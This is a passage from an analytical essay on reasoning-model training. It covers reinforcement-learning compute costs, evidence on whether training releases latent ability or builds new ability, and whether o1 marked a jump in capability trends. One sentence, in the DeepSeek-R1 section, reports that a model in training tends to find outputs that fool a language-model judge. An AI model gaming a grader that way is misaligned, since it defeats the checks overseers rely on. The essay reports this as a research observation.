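| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1 | 2 | 11 | 5.5 times |

Epoch AI reports that OpenAI used about ten times as much compute for o3's reasoning training as for o1's, and released o3 only four months after o1. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 on reasoning training was enough for "huge gains", and that companies were working to raise spending to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars.

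In July 2025, xAI announced that it had trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 chips. According to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, the company said it had used ten times as much compute for this stage as it had for Grok 3. Epoch AI's *Grok 4 training resources* estimates that training Grok 4 cost about $490 million in total, though it warns that xAI's statements about compute are often vague. If half of that money went to reinforcement learning, that stage cost about 245 times as much as it did for DeepSeek-R1.

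Reasoning training can reduce the amount of pretraining a developer needs, as well as improve a finished model. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI very likely used less compute to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than its predecessor GPT-4.5, because further reasoning training on a smaller model gave better returns. Epoch gives the hypothetical example of a developer who used to spend $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. With the new techniques, the developer gets the same performance from $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training, which reduces the total from $202 million to $22 million.

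Ord doubts that training can keep producing such large gains from so little compute. OpenAI's announcement of o1 includes two charts of its AIME score, one against reinforcement learning compute and one against inference compute, the compute used for each answer. By his reading, 100 times the inference compute raises the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times the reinforcement learning compute raises it only from about 33% to 66%. The line for reinforcement learning is about half as steep, so he estimates that going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute. This roughly matches a later OpenAI chart, in which the score rises from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning compute increases 10,000-fold, from an early stage of o1's training to the finished o3.

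He equates a jump such as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with a 100-fold increase in pretraining. Earlier estimates equated that with about 1,000 times the inference compute. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, or 1,000,000 times the compute. He thinks developers had already managed roughly that increase by late 2025 while no more than doubling the total training cost, because they had started from almost no reinforcement learning. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by a million. He expected one or two more jumps in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5 before cheap gains from reinforcement learning ran out.

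Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that Ord draws strong conclusions from a few points on charts without numbers. His paper partly answers this by reproducing a version of the o1 charts that marks relative amounts of compute, but the points are still few, and nearly all come from one company and one exam. Epoch's better objection is that training methods improve. In one study of smaller models, a newer method of reinforcement learning produced a line more than twice as steep as an older method. Doubling the slope would erase the difference Ord found between the two kinds of compute.

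Ord's argument about the starting point holds whatever the exact slope. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, its compute can't keep growing tenfold every few months. It can grow only about as fast as total training compute, which has risen fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

### Falling prices, longer answers

More reinforcement learning can also make answers cheaper. Ord found that o3 needed about a third as many tokens as o1 for the same score, and GPT-5 about a third as many as o3. For a company with many users, cutting the cost of every answer by two-thirds is clearly worth a slightly more expensive training run.

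Other savings come from smaller models, better software and better chips. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. For reasoning models, the price of reaching a given score is more informative than the price per token, because a token may cost a tenth as much while an answer takes 30 times as many tokens.

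Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected the prices of running models on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten a year. They attribute about a factor of three a year to better algorithms, and the rest to competition and cheaper hardware.

At these rates, a 30-fold increase in the cost of an answer would disappear in about a year and a half to two years. Epoch AI gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell by less, about threefold in eight months.

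By contrast, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running the leading models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models grew larger and reasoned for longer. A price comparison therefore has to specify whether it covers a fixed level of performance or the best models available at the time.

Prices may also have fallen less for ordinary work than for benchmark tasks. Developers often cut running costs by training a small model on a larger model's answers, and Epoch AI warns that such models tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks and to be more brittle elsewhere. Models below a certain size may also be unable to handle long, varied tasks, however well developers train them.

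## Did reasoning training release an existing ability or build a new one?

The researchers who expected large gains from cheap post-training assumed that trained models already had abilities they weren't using. The roughly tenfold gain that Epoch AI estimated for reasoning models doesn't show whether they were right, because a new ability could produce the same scores. To find out, researchers have compared models before and after reasoning training, mostly using public models because nobody outside OpenAI can examine the base model behind o1.

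### Learning from marked answers

OpenAI called o1's training "highly data-efficient" but gave few details. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, described a comparable method in full. Their clearest experiment is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without first copying any worked examples. (DeepSeek-R1 itself went through several more stages, partly because R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning.)

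The model is given a problem, told to write its reasoning and then its answer, and makes 16 attempts. A program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the model's code on a set of tests, and gives a reward if the result is correct. The model also gets a reward for following the required format. Nobody grades the reasoning, and the researchers chose not to use another language model as the judge because a model in training tends to find outputs that fool such a judge.

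The algorithm then compares each attempt with the others on the same problem:

score = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt scores +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the right attempts more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If all 16 attempts fail, they all get the same reward, and the model learns nothing about how to solve that problem. So the training can only start from solutions that the model already produces sometimes.

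R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 problems in each. Its average score on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% when its most common answer to each problem was used. Its answers grew much longer, and it reexamined its own work more often. At one point it suddenly began to write "wait" far more often while reconsidering a step.

Guo and colleagues describe this as a model developing strategies by itself, but they also conclude that pretrained models "inherently possess substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks". In an appendix, they explain that the base model's training data included a great deal of mathematics and code, some of it with worked reasoning, so the model could already generate plausible solutions for the reasoning training to select.

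The starting score of 15.6% is compatible with either view. If the base model solved about five of the 30 problems every time and had no chance at the others, training made new problems solvable. If it instead solved every problem about once in six attempts, training only made it more consistent.

### What repeated attempts reveal

To tell these cases apart, researchers let the model try each problem many times and use pass@k, the share of problems that it solves at least once in k attempts. If the chance of solving a problem in one attempt is p, the chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Here is an imaginary model on four problems:

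| Problem | One attempt, before training | One attempt, after training | 256 attempts, before | 256 attempts, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 30% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 2% | 50% | 99% | 100% |
| C | 1% | 0% | 92% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 8% | 35% | 73% | 50% |

Training has made a single answer four times as likely to be right, but it hasn't made any new problem solvable. The model has also stopped producing the unusual solution that problem C requires.

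Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found much the same pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. In one experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model from Qwen, Alibaba's family of public models, on 2,000 competition problems. The table gives its scores on those problems and on new ones.

| Training steps | Training problems, one attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, one attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
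| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. A trained version solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues also used the base model to calculate how probable the trained model's solutions were. These solutions resembled the ones the base model was most likely to write, although this test covered only two problems.

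The researchers conclude that training often narrows the set of problems a model can solve, but their figures make this less certain. After 150 steps, the drop is less than one point. They also compared six reinforcement learning algorithms. Three of the resulting models did very slightly better than the base model on the new problems with 256 attempts, and all six did on 500 problems from MATH.

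The later decline may be partly due to overtraining on too few problems. By step 450, the model had trained on each problem about 29 times, whereas R1-Zero went through its training problems only 1.6 times. Between steps 150 and 450, the model's single-attempt score rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on new ones. The safer conclusion is that training hardly changed which problems the model could solve but greatly changed how often it solved them.

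### Lucky answers

A correct answer among a thousand attempts may be a lucky guess. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random 1,024 times, the number of attempts Yue and colleagues used for this exam, would hit the answer to a given problem with this probability:

1 − 0.999^1,024 ≈ 64%

It would therefore solve about 19 of the 30 problems by chance. Real models don't guess so evenly, but luck probably helps a base model more than a trained one, because the base model's answers are more varied.

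To reduce this problem, the researchers removed 12 AIME problems that the base model could sometimes answer without reasoning. The pattern was similar on the other 18. They then read the successful solutions to the hardest of these, which a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. The base model had solved seven such problems. It had at least one valid solution to five of them and none to another, and the remaining case was unclear. The trained model had valid solutions to four out of six. This shows that the base model can sometimes reason its way to a difficult answer, but not that it is better than the trained model.

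Judging whether the reasoning is valid isn't easy either. The paper includes one of the base model's solutions as an example of correct reasoning. The problem is to find how many of a town's 900 people own all four of certain items. The model should add 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 2,024, but it writes 1,924. Later it should subtract 905, but it subtracts 805. The two mistakes cancel out, so it gets the right answer, 73.

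The model also corrects itself in the same solution. Its first calculation gives a negative number of people, and it writes that this is impossible and starts again. A model without reasoning training can therefore catch at least some of its own mistakes, even if it needed luck to finish this problem.

Programming is a better test because a faulty program is very unlikely to pass every check by chance. On a sample of about 50 programming problems, a model solved 23 before reinforcement learning and 20 afterwards, including one it had not solved before. That could be a sign of a new ability, but the original model might also have solved the problem with more attempts.

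### Better sampling from an untrained model

If reinforcement learning mainly makes good solutions more frequent, a similar effect should be possible without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this using only the probabilities a model assigns to its own text. They raised the probability of each complete solution to the fourth power, so that a solution twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

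This differs from lowering the temperature, the usual way to make a model less random, because lowering the temperature sharpens the choice of one token at a time. Suppose a problem has two possible opening steps. The first leads to one solution with a probability of 40%, and the second leads to three solutions with a probability of 20% each. Sharpening token by token favours the second opening because its total probability is 60%, and the model would choose it about 84% of the time. Sharpening whole solutions favours the first opening by about the same margin because it leads to the most probable solution.

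A model can't list every possible solution, so the method approximates doing so. The model writes a passage, goes back to a random point and rewrites everything after it. The program chooses between the two versions, favoring the more probable one. It repeats this process ten times for every 192 tokens. It doesn't use the correct answer at any point.

The table gives results for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters that specialises in mathematics.

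| Method | MATH (500 problems) | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Lower temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Karan and Du's method | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on MATH | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

The new sampling method nearly matches reinforcement learning on mathematics and science, and beats it on programming, which the training did not cover. But on MATH, 19 points of the method's 25-point gain over ordinary sampling come from lowering the temperature, which takes no extra compute. Reinforcement learning added 29 points over ordinary sampling, which was a poor way to use this model, but about 10 points over the same model at a lower temperature.

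This is good evidence of latent ability, but only for fairly short solutions. On MATH, Karan and Du's solutions averaged 679 tokens and the trained model's averaged 671, so neither model was doing the kind of long search that R1-Zero learned. Their method used about 8.8 times as many tokens as writing one solution. By their formula, this multiple grows in proportion to length, so a 10,000-token solution would take about 130 times as many tokens as writing it once. The method also relies on the model assigning correct solutions relatively high probability, so it can't be expected to find very improbable ones.

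### A thousand examples

Early in 2025, two groups taught models to reason at length with very little training. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,000 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and had Google's Gemini write out the reasoning for each. They selected 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety, and fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on them in 26 minutes on 16 chips. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 8 problems (26.7%) to 15 (50.0%).

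Another language model graded only 53.6% of the 1,000 sample solutions as correct. The Qwen model therefore probably learned little mathematics from them, but rather a way of working, such as writing at length and reconsidering its steps. Training on all 59,000 examples raised the score only to 53.3%, one more problem solved than with the 1,000. If the examples had mainly taught new knowledge, the larger set would probably have helped more.

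In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) got similar results with 817 examples. Their model scored 57.1% on AIME, compared with 6.5% for an earlier approach that used over 100 times as many. They argue that a few good examples show a model how to use knowledge it already has. They expect this to work only if pretraining covered the subject thoroughly and the model has enough room to write out its reasoning.

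These experiments don't prove that all the ability was already in the model, because some of it may have come from Gemini. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions could solve more problems than its base model even when both were given many attempts. Their models trained by reinforcement learning generally could not. The 26 minutes also don't include the work of training Gemini to reason, and Ye and colleagues used existing reasoning models to help choose their 817 problems from tens of millions.

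The result also depends on the training data of recent models. According to Ye and colleagues, Meta's Llama 2 was trained on 1.8 trillion tokens in total, while Llama 3 used 3.7 trillion for mathematical reasoning alone. Guo and colleagues say that the web pages used to train DeepSeek's base model included many answers written by OpenAI's models. A thousand examples may be enough to bring out a style of reasoning that already appears many times in a model's training data. They might do much less for GPT-3, which was trained on far less text, all of it from before chatbots explained their answers.

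This weakens the support for the original argument, which researchers made about the models of 2020. A base model from late 2024 may have large unused abilities partly because developers had added more reasoning to the training text since 2020.

Some developers now do this on purpose. The 2026 report *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* describes a "reasoning stage" in its base model's training. When a base model has already had some reasoning training, comparing it with its later versions no longer shows what such training adds.

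### What older methods could not reach

If GPT-4o already had most of o1's ability, older techniques should have brought out a good part of it. Epoch AI tested this on GPQA by giving GPT-4o more inference compute, either to vote among many answers or to revise one repeatedly. The Decoder reports that even with a million tokens, GPT-4o remained well below o1-preview. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4o would still be more than 10 points behind after $1,000 of output if the trend continued. Similarly, Muennighoff and colleagues found that a vote over 64 answers from the original Qwen model did not match their fine-tuned version.

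These results are compatible with the findings on repeated attempts, because pass@k assumes that somebody can recognise the right answer. If a model solves a problem once in 500 attempts, a vote among the attempts will almost certainly choose a wrong answer. A user without an answer key can't do much better, unless a computer can check the answers. So a model may have an ability by the pass@k measure that is useless in practice.

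With enough attempts, almost anything counts as a latent ability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomical number of attempts, even random text would contain a correct solution. A more useful measure is how much information it takes to pick out the correct attempt. Choosing one attempt out of 1,024 takes 10 bits, and one out of a trillion takes about 40. By this measure, latent ability is a matter of degree. Donoway and colleagues' excess description length applies a similar idea to training.

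A stronger reason to think that training built something new is that no prompt had made older models search at length, drop failed approaches and learn from the failures. Huang and colleagues had little success with prompts for self-correction, and even after fine-tuning, a simple prompt did little to extend the search. When Muennighoff and colleagues added the word "Wait" each time their model was about to stop, its AIME score rose from 50.0% to 56.7%, or two more problems. The score then levelled off, and adding the word too often could make the model repeat itself.

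Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, argues that most of the apparent benefit of longer thinking in simple test-time scaling comes from comparing full answers with ones that researchers had cut short. Models like DeepSeek-R1, which instead learn to think for longer during reinforcement learning, exceed their earlier best scores.

The model may have had the ability before training, even though prompts failed to release it. Muennighoff's model began to reason at length after 26 minutes of training, which is very little time to build such a skill from nothing. The evidence counts more clearly against the idea that prompts and voting would be enough to release the ability.

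### Skills in combination

Yue and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning tends to stay within a base model's abilities because the number of possible texts is so large. A text that departs far from what the model usually writes will almost always be nonsense and earn no reward. Programs that learned Go from scratch had far fewer options at each move, so they could discover good strategies by trial and error.

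However, training can build on its own results. Suppose a hard problem requires five skills, and a base model uses each of them correctly 5% of the time. If these are independent, it will use all five in only one attempt out of 3.2 million:

0.05^5 ≈ 0.0000003

If practice on easier problems, which need only one skill each, raises all five rates to 80%, the model will solve the hard problem in about a third of its attempts (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). The base model had every skill, but no realistic number of attempts would have produced the solution. One could call this releasing five old abilities or building a new one, but either way, further training could keep making new problems solvable.

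In the 2025 ProRL paper, a group at Nvidia reported that a small model trained for much longer than usual solved problems on which the original model had failed in every attempt. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim for training that follows a curriculum. But a run of failures doesn't prove that a problem was beyond the original model. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

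The length of training may explain much of the disagreement. The Qwen model whose range narrowed had trained for 450 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. When Yue and colleagues let a model make 32 attempts at each training problem instead of 8, it solved slightly more problems over many attempts, though still fewer than the base model. They left open whether models from much larger training runs would eventually overtake the base model.

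For short training runs on small and medium-sized models, the evidence favours the view that reasoning training released an existing ability. Most of the improvement came from more reliably producing the kinds of solution that the base model already wrote occasionally. The effect of the largest runs is much less clear. They used at least thousands of times as much reinforcement learning as these experiments, and their developers have not published the base models that outsiders would need for a comparison.

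## Did the argument predict a continuation or a jump?

The people who argued for cheap gains disagreed about how the gains would arrive. Cotra expected gradual improvement from many sources, Lifland and colleagues projected a steady trend, and Aschenbrenner expected sudden steps. Here, reasoning models count as a continuation if their gain fits the trend that a specified measure had followed before September 2024, and as a jump if their gain exceeded that trend by more than the usual scatter around it. A jump can be a single rise in level, after which the old pace resumes, or a lasting change of pace.

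Whether reasoning models were a continuation or a jump depends on the measure. Measured as a post-training enhancement, reasoning produced about as large a gain as the argument forecast, though the forecast was too loose to be proven wrong. An index of general capability shows a jump, then growth more than twice as fast as before. The length of task that models can complete did not jump at o1, and whether it grew faster afterwards depends on the choice of tasks.

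### The size of the gain

Lifland and colleagues used techniques published up to late 2023 to estimate that the combined gain from enhancements was growing tenfold a year. OpenAI released the full o1 about a year later, in December 2024, and Ho and Berg estimated the gain from reasoning at around tenfold, which at first sight closely matches the forecast.

The two numbers measure different things, however. The forecast covered all enhancements on an average task, while Ho and Berg measured one technique on mathematics and science, where it works best. If reasoning alone accounted for the year's tenfold growth, everything else that developers added in 2024 would have to have contributed nothing. The forecast also concerned growth beyond the best combination of existing techniques, but Ho and Berg compared against ordinary models such as GPT-4o, which had only some of those techniques.

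Both numbers are also so uncertain that almost any outcome would have matched them. Lifland and colleagues guessed many of their inputs and thought any rate from fourfold to fortyfold a year was defensible. Ho and Berg's individual estimates run from 1 to 100.

Anson Ho of Epoch AI later collected estimates of progress in AI methods. The only other growth rate he lists for post-training is Anthropic's, at threefold a year. Anthropic called it an informal estimate and gave no reasoning. At that rate, a tenfold gain arriving at once would equal about two years of progress, so it would be a jump by Anthropic's estimate but a continuation by the other forecast.

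Ho and Berg noted that reasoning was about as large an enhancement as other single techniques. But this comparison doesn't show whether such enhancements arrive at a steady rate.

### A step in the capability index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. The scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In Epoch AI's September 2026 edition, the best score rose by less than four points in 15 months, from 126.2 for GPT-4 to 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. It then rose by almost 13 points in the six months from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1.

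Epoch AI fitted one trend line to record-setting non-reasoning models and another to record-setting reasoning models. The non-reasoning line rises by about 6 points a year and the reasoning line by 14. Each line has a band that should contain the next record-setting model 90% of the time. The table compares the first reasoning models with the non-reasoning line.

| Model | Release | Score | Ordinary trend at that date | Top of the 90% band |
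| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 135.8 | 132.6 | 137.7 |
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.6 | 132.6 | 137.7 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | 134.3 | 139.2 |

By this test, the models OpenAI released in September were good but unsurprising. The jump came in December with the full o1, which was 8.4 points above the trend line, or nearly 16 months of progress at the old pace.

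This verdict relies on hindsight, because five of the ten models used to fit the ordinary trend came out after o1-preview. Somebody forecasting in early September 2024 would have had only the other five. A straight line fitted to those five rises by 2.3 points a year and reaches about 129 on 12 September, so even o1-preview would have been more than six points above the line. But a line fitted to only five models is unreliable, especially since the 90% interval for GPT-4's score alone runs from 121 to 130.

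DeepSeek offers a cleaner comparison because it built an ordinary model and a reasoning model on the same base, so pretraining can't explain the difference in their scores. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, scores 133.1, and DeepSeek-R1, released 25 days later, scores 139.7. The difference is about a year of progress at the old pace.

### Did the acceleration begin before o1?

In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated the acceleration to 8 April 2024, five months before o1-preview, with a 90% interval ending in August 2024. The pace rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. Taken literally, this means progress sped up before any of the leading models were reasoning models, and reasoning models only maintained the new pace.

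But the method requires the two lines to meet at the break, so it cannot represent a sudden step. If the scores contain a step, the closest fit starts the steeper line early enough to reach the higher level in time. The two separate lines in the September 2026 edition show how large this effect can be. On 12 September 2024, the reasoning line is 4.7 points above the ordinary one. If the lines are extended backwards, they cross in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model. An estimated break in April is therefore what we would expect if nothing had changed until September.

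But the rate of improvement may have changed earlier. Between February and June 2024, the record rose by 3.5 points with ordinary models only, a pace of about 11 points a year. This period is too short to establish a trend.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a method that allows for a jump. It fitted eight kinds of curve to early data from the ECI, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a programming benchmark, then checked how well each curve predicted later models' results. On the first three measures, the best predictions came from separate lines for ordinary and reasoning models, with a one-off jump between them and progress two to three times as fast afterwards. Several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted the data well, so a gradual speed-up remains possible.

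WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no tools, a setting that developers' reinforcement learning had not focused on. This fits the idea that the jump happened where developers trained for it. However, there was only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break would be hard to detect. The other three measures lean towards programming and mathematics, so they may overstate how general the acceleration was.

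The labels are also rough. Epoch AI counts every model released after February 2025 as a reasoning model, so the comparison is largely between two periods. Reinforcement learning, longer answers and visible reasoning all spread within the same few months, and the effect labelled "reasoning" in the index combines all three.

More fundamentally, the shape of the curve depends on the statistical model behind the ECI. *General capability*, an online essay, compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. A different statistical model could stretch one part of the ECI scale and compress another, and a bend in the curve might shrink or disappear. The comparison between DeepSeek's two models does not depend on the shape of a trend, so it is better evidence that reasoning training produced a real gain.

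### No step in task length

On the task set that METR (2026) introduced in January 2026, the time horizon of the best models (the task length at which they succeed half the time) doubled every 131 days from 2023 onwards and every 89 days from 2024 onwards. The doubling time since 2019 was 196 days, so the growth rate seems to have more than doubled.

Whether o1 played any part in this is less clear. The table starts from GPT-4's time horizon of 5.4 minutes on METR's older task set and doubles it every 196 days. The last column gives METR's measurements on that set, with confidence intervals.

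| Model | Release | Expected horizon, minutes | Measured horizon, minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 28 | 19 (9–34) |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 37 | 22 (12–41) |
| o1 | December 2024 | 52 | 39 (18–84) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 80 | 91 (46–163) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 119 | 137 (67–271) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 175 | 289 (109–1,225) |

The first reasoning models were, if anything, below the expected trend. A month after o1-preview, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached a horizon of 30 minutes without any reasoning training. The largest change in 2024 came before reasoning models, when the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the best horizon from under 9 minutes to 19. Every expected value in the table lies within the measured interval, so the whole period looks like a continuation on these tasks. The comparison is slightly biased toward that view,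 because some of the later models were used to estimate the 196-day rate.

Switching to METR's newer task set is enough to change the result from a continuation to an acceleration. GPT-4's horizon falls to 3.5 minutes and GPT-5's rises to 214. The same calculation now predicts 78 minutes for GPT-5, well below the measured interval of 117 to 480. For Claude Opus 4.5 it predicts 114 minutes, against a measured 320. METR's researchers consider the new set an improvement, but they think its mix of difficulty is probably slightly different.

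The time-horizon scale may account for part of the fast growth in 2024. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they take people longer. He found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed this range in 2023 and 2024, so some of the rise with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 may reflect only a small improvement. The growth in 2025 is more impressive, because by then the models were past this range.

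These numbers are too imprecise to show what happened within a few months. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet is obviously more capable. The recent values are even less certain. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more, and in March 2026 it announced that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. One of the original study's main authors, writing for METR in January 2026, thought many readers overstated the precision of the estimates. By November, capabilities were also getting harder to measure, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

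### What the earlier writers committed themselves to

Because a trend can continue for reasons nobody foresaw, the table below scores the main texts from before o1 on which enhancements they named and which falsifiable predictions they made.

| Text | What it named | What it missed | Timing | Size | Sudden or gradual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reynolds and McDonell (2021) | Writing out reasoning before the answer | Training a model to do so | None | None | None |
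| Kokotajlo (2021) | Longer running, reinforcement learning on the whole system | One model writing one long chain of thought | 2025 | None | Gradual |
| Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) | Inference compute in place of training compute | Training a model to use the extra compute | None | Up to 1,000 times for most tasks | None |
| Christiano (2023) | Chain of thought, tools, neglected agents | The value of training on final results | None | None | A burst is possible |
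| Anderljung and colleagues (2023) | Prompts, tools, scaffolds, fine-tuning | Training a model to reason | None | None | Jumps |
| Cotra (2023) | Notes, revision, days of thought on one question | Reinforcement learning on checked answers | Within five years | None | Gradual |
| Davidson and colleagues (2023) | Chain of thought, verifiers, self-generated data | Their combination in large-scale training | None | Past gains only | None |
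| Lifland and colleagues (2024) | The growth of the combined gain | Any particular new technique | Yearly rate | Ten times a year | Steady |
| Aschenbrenner (2024) | Very long chains of thought, learned error correction | How to score the attempts | By the end of 2027 | Perhaps 1,000 times | Sudden |

Few of these authors made predictions specific enough to be clearly wrong. Lifland and colleagues gave a yearly rate but asked readers not to take it seriously. Aschenbrenner made firm claims about when the gains would come and how suddenly, but hedged their size with "might". Kokotajlo came closest on the date, since OpenAI released o1-preview a few months before 2025, but he hardly expected the gains to be cheap.

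The best guess about the method may have come from habryka, who predicted in a comment on Christiano's essay that OpenAI would rely mostly on reinforcement learning. Christiano expected little from training on final results, and nearly the opposite happened.

The techniques behind o1 were public by the end of 2022: chain of thought, verifiers, training on a model's own checked answers, and reinforcement learning. A reader of the survey by Davidson and colleagues could have listed all four, but could not have learned from that list to combine them, much less what the combination would achieve. Used separately, the techniques gave hardly any sign that a model could learn to search through a problem for thousands of tokens.

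Known gains from separate techniques would not have predicted the combined gain, which can be smaller or larger than they imply. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, combining several improvements to the design and training of a small model gave a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of 7.9, while multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7. Reasoning training seems to have produced a larger gain than its separate parts implied, at least on long problems. So a writer who named the techniques behind reasoning models deserves credit for knowing where to look, and somewhat less for predicting the models themselves.

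### Smooth trends and rare inventions

A forecast of tenfold growth every year assumes that improvements come fairly regularly. Recent work on pretraining suggests that improvements may come irregularly even when the measured trend is smooth.

Earlier researchers had estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* accounts for a 3,360-fold gain from known improvements. Replacing the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, with the Transformer, the kind used in today's language models, contributes a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and the amount of training text contributes a factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the 3,360-fold gain on a logarithmic scale.

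Both changes help more when the model is trained with more compute, so measured efficiency rose year after year as developers applied the same two ideas to larger models. Progress in methods looks exponential when measured against an LSTM, but much of it disappears against a Transformer, because the later growth came from more compute. The experiments used networks of at most 29 million parameters, so the figures for large models are extrapolated far beyond the sizes tested.

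Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, thinks that changes to the core learning method, apart from the Transformer itself with well-chosen settings, have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He credits much of the remaining progress to better data, longer contexts and tuning for particular hardware, and argues that such tuning has a ceiling. He admits that he has never trained a language model and wrote the essay quickly, so his numbers are rough. His distinction between finding new ideas and getting more out of old ones is still useful.

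MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that, with post-training included, the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, compared with about threefold in older data on pretraining. But MIRI measured the compute needed to reach a level that another developer has already reached, and developers who are catching up can train on the leader's answers. The estimate may therefore be weak evidence of how fast the leaders themselves advance.

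Estimates of this kind are also easily distorted. Ho points to GPT-5, which came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of about 240 million in a year. Ho guesses that all progress in methods amounts to a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50.

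*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) attributes perhaps 99% of the historical gain to advances that only help when used with a lot of compute. It left out chain of thought, answer selection and reinforcement learning, so its result applies to o1 only by analogy. Ho thinks the analogy holds. He writes that reasoning training would probably have been wasted on GPT-2 and became valuable at the scale of GPT-4 and GPT-5. Developers could have had the idea years earlier and still needed large models to find out that it worked.

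Josephson also quotes Amodei as saying that the improvements leading companies find are often about 1.2-fold, sometimes twofold, and occasionally tenfold. Suppose that over three years developers find one tenfold improvement and twelve 1.2-fold improvements, evenly spread. If the gains multiply fully, the total is about 89-fold, or an average of 4.5-fold a year. The year with the tenfold improvement brings a gain of about 21-fold, and each of the others about twofold. A forecaster who predicted the average each year would be off by more than a factor of two every time. Reasoning was about the size of Amodei's rare improvements, so a trend like Lifland and colleagues' could be right over a decade and still not predict the jump in 2024.

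### Three readings of 2024

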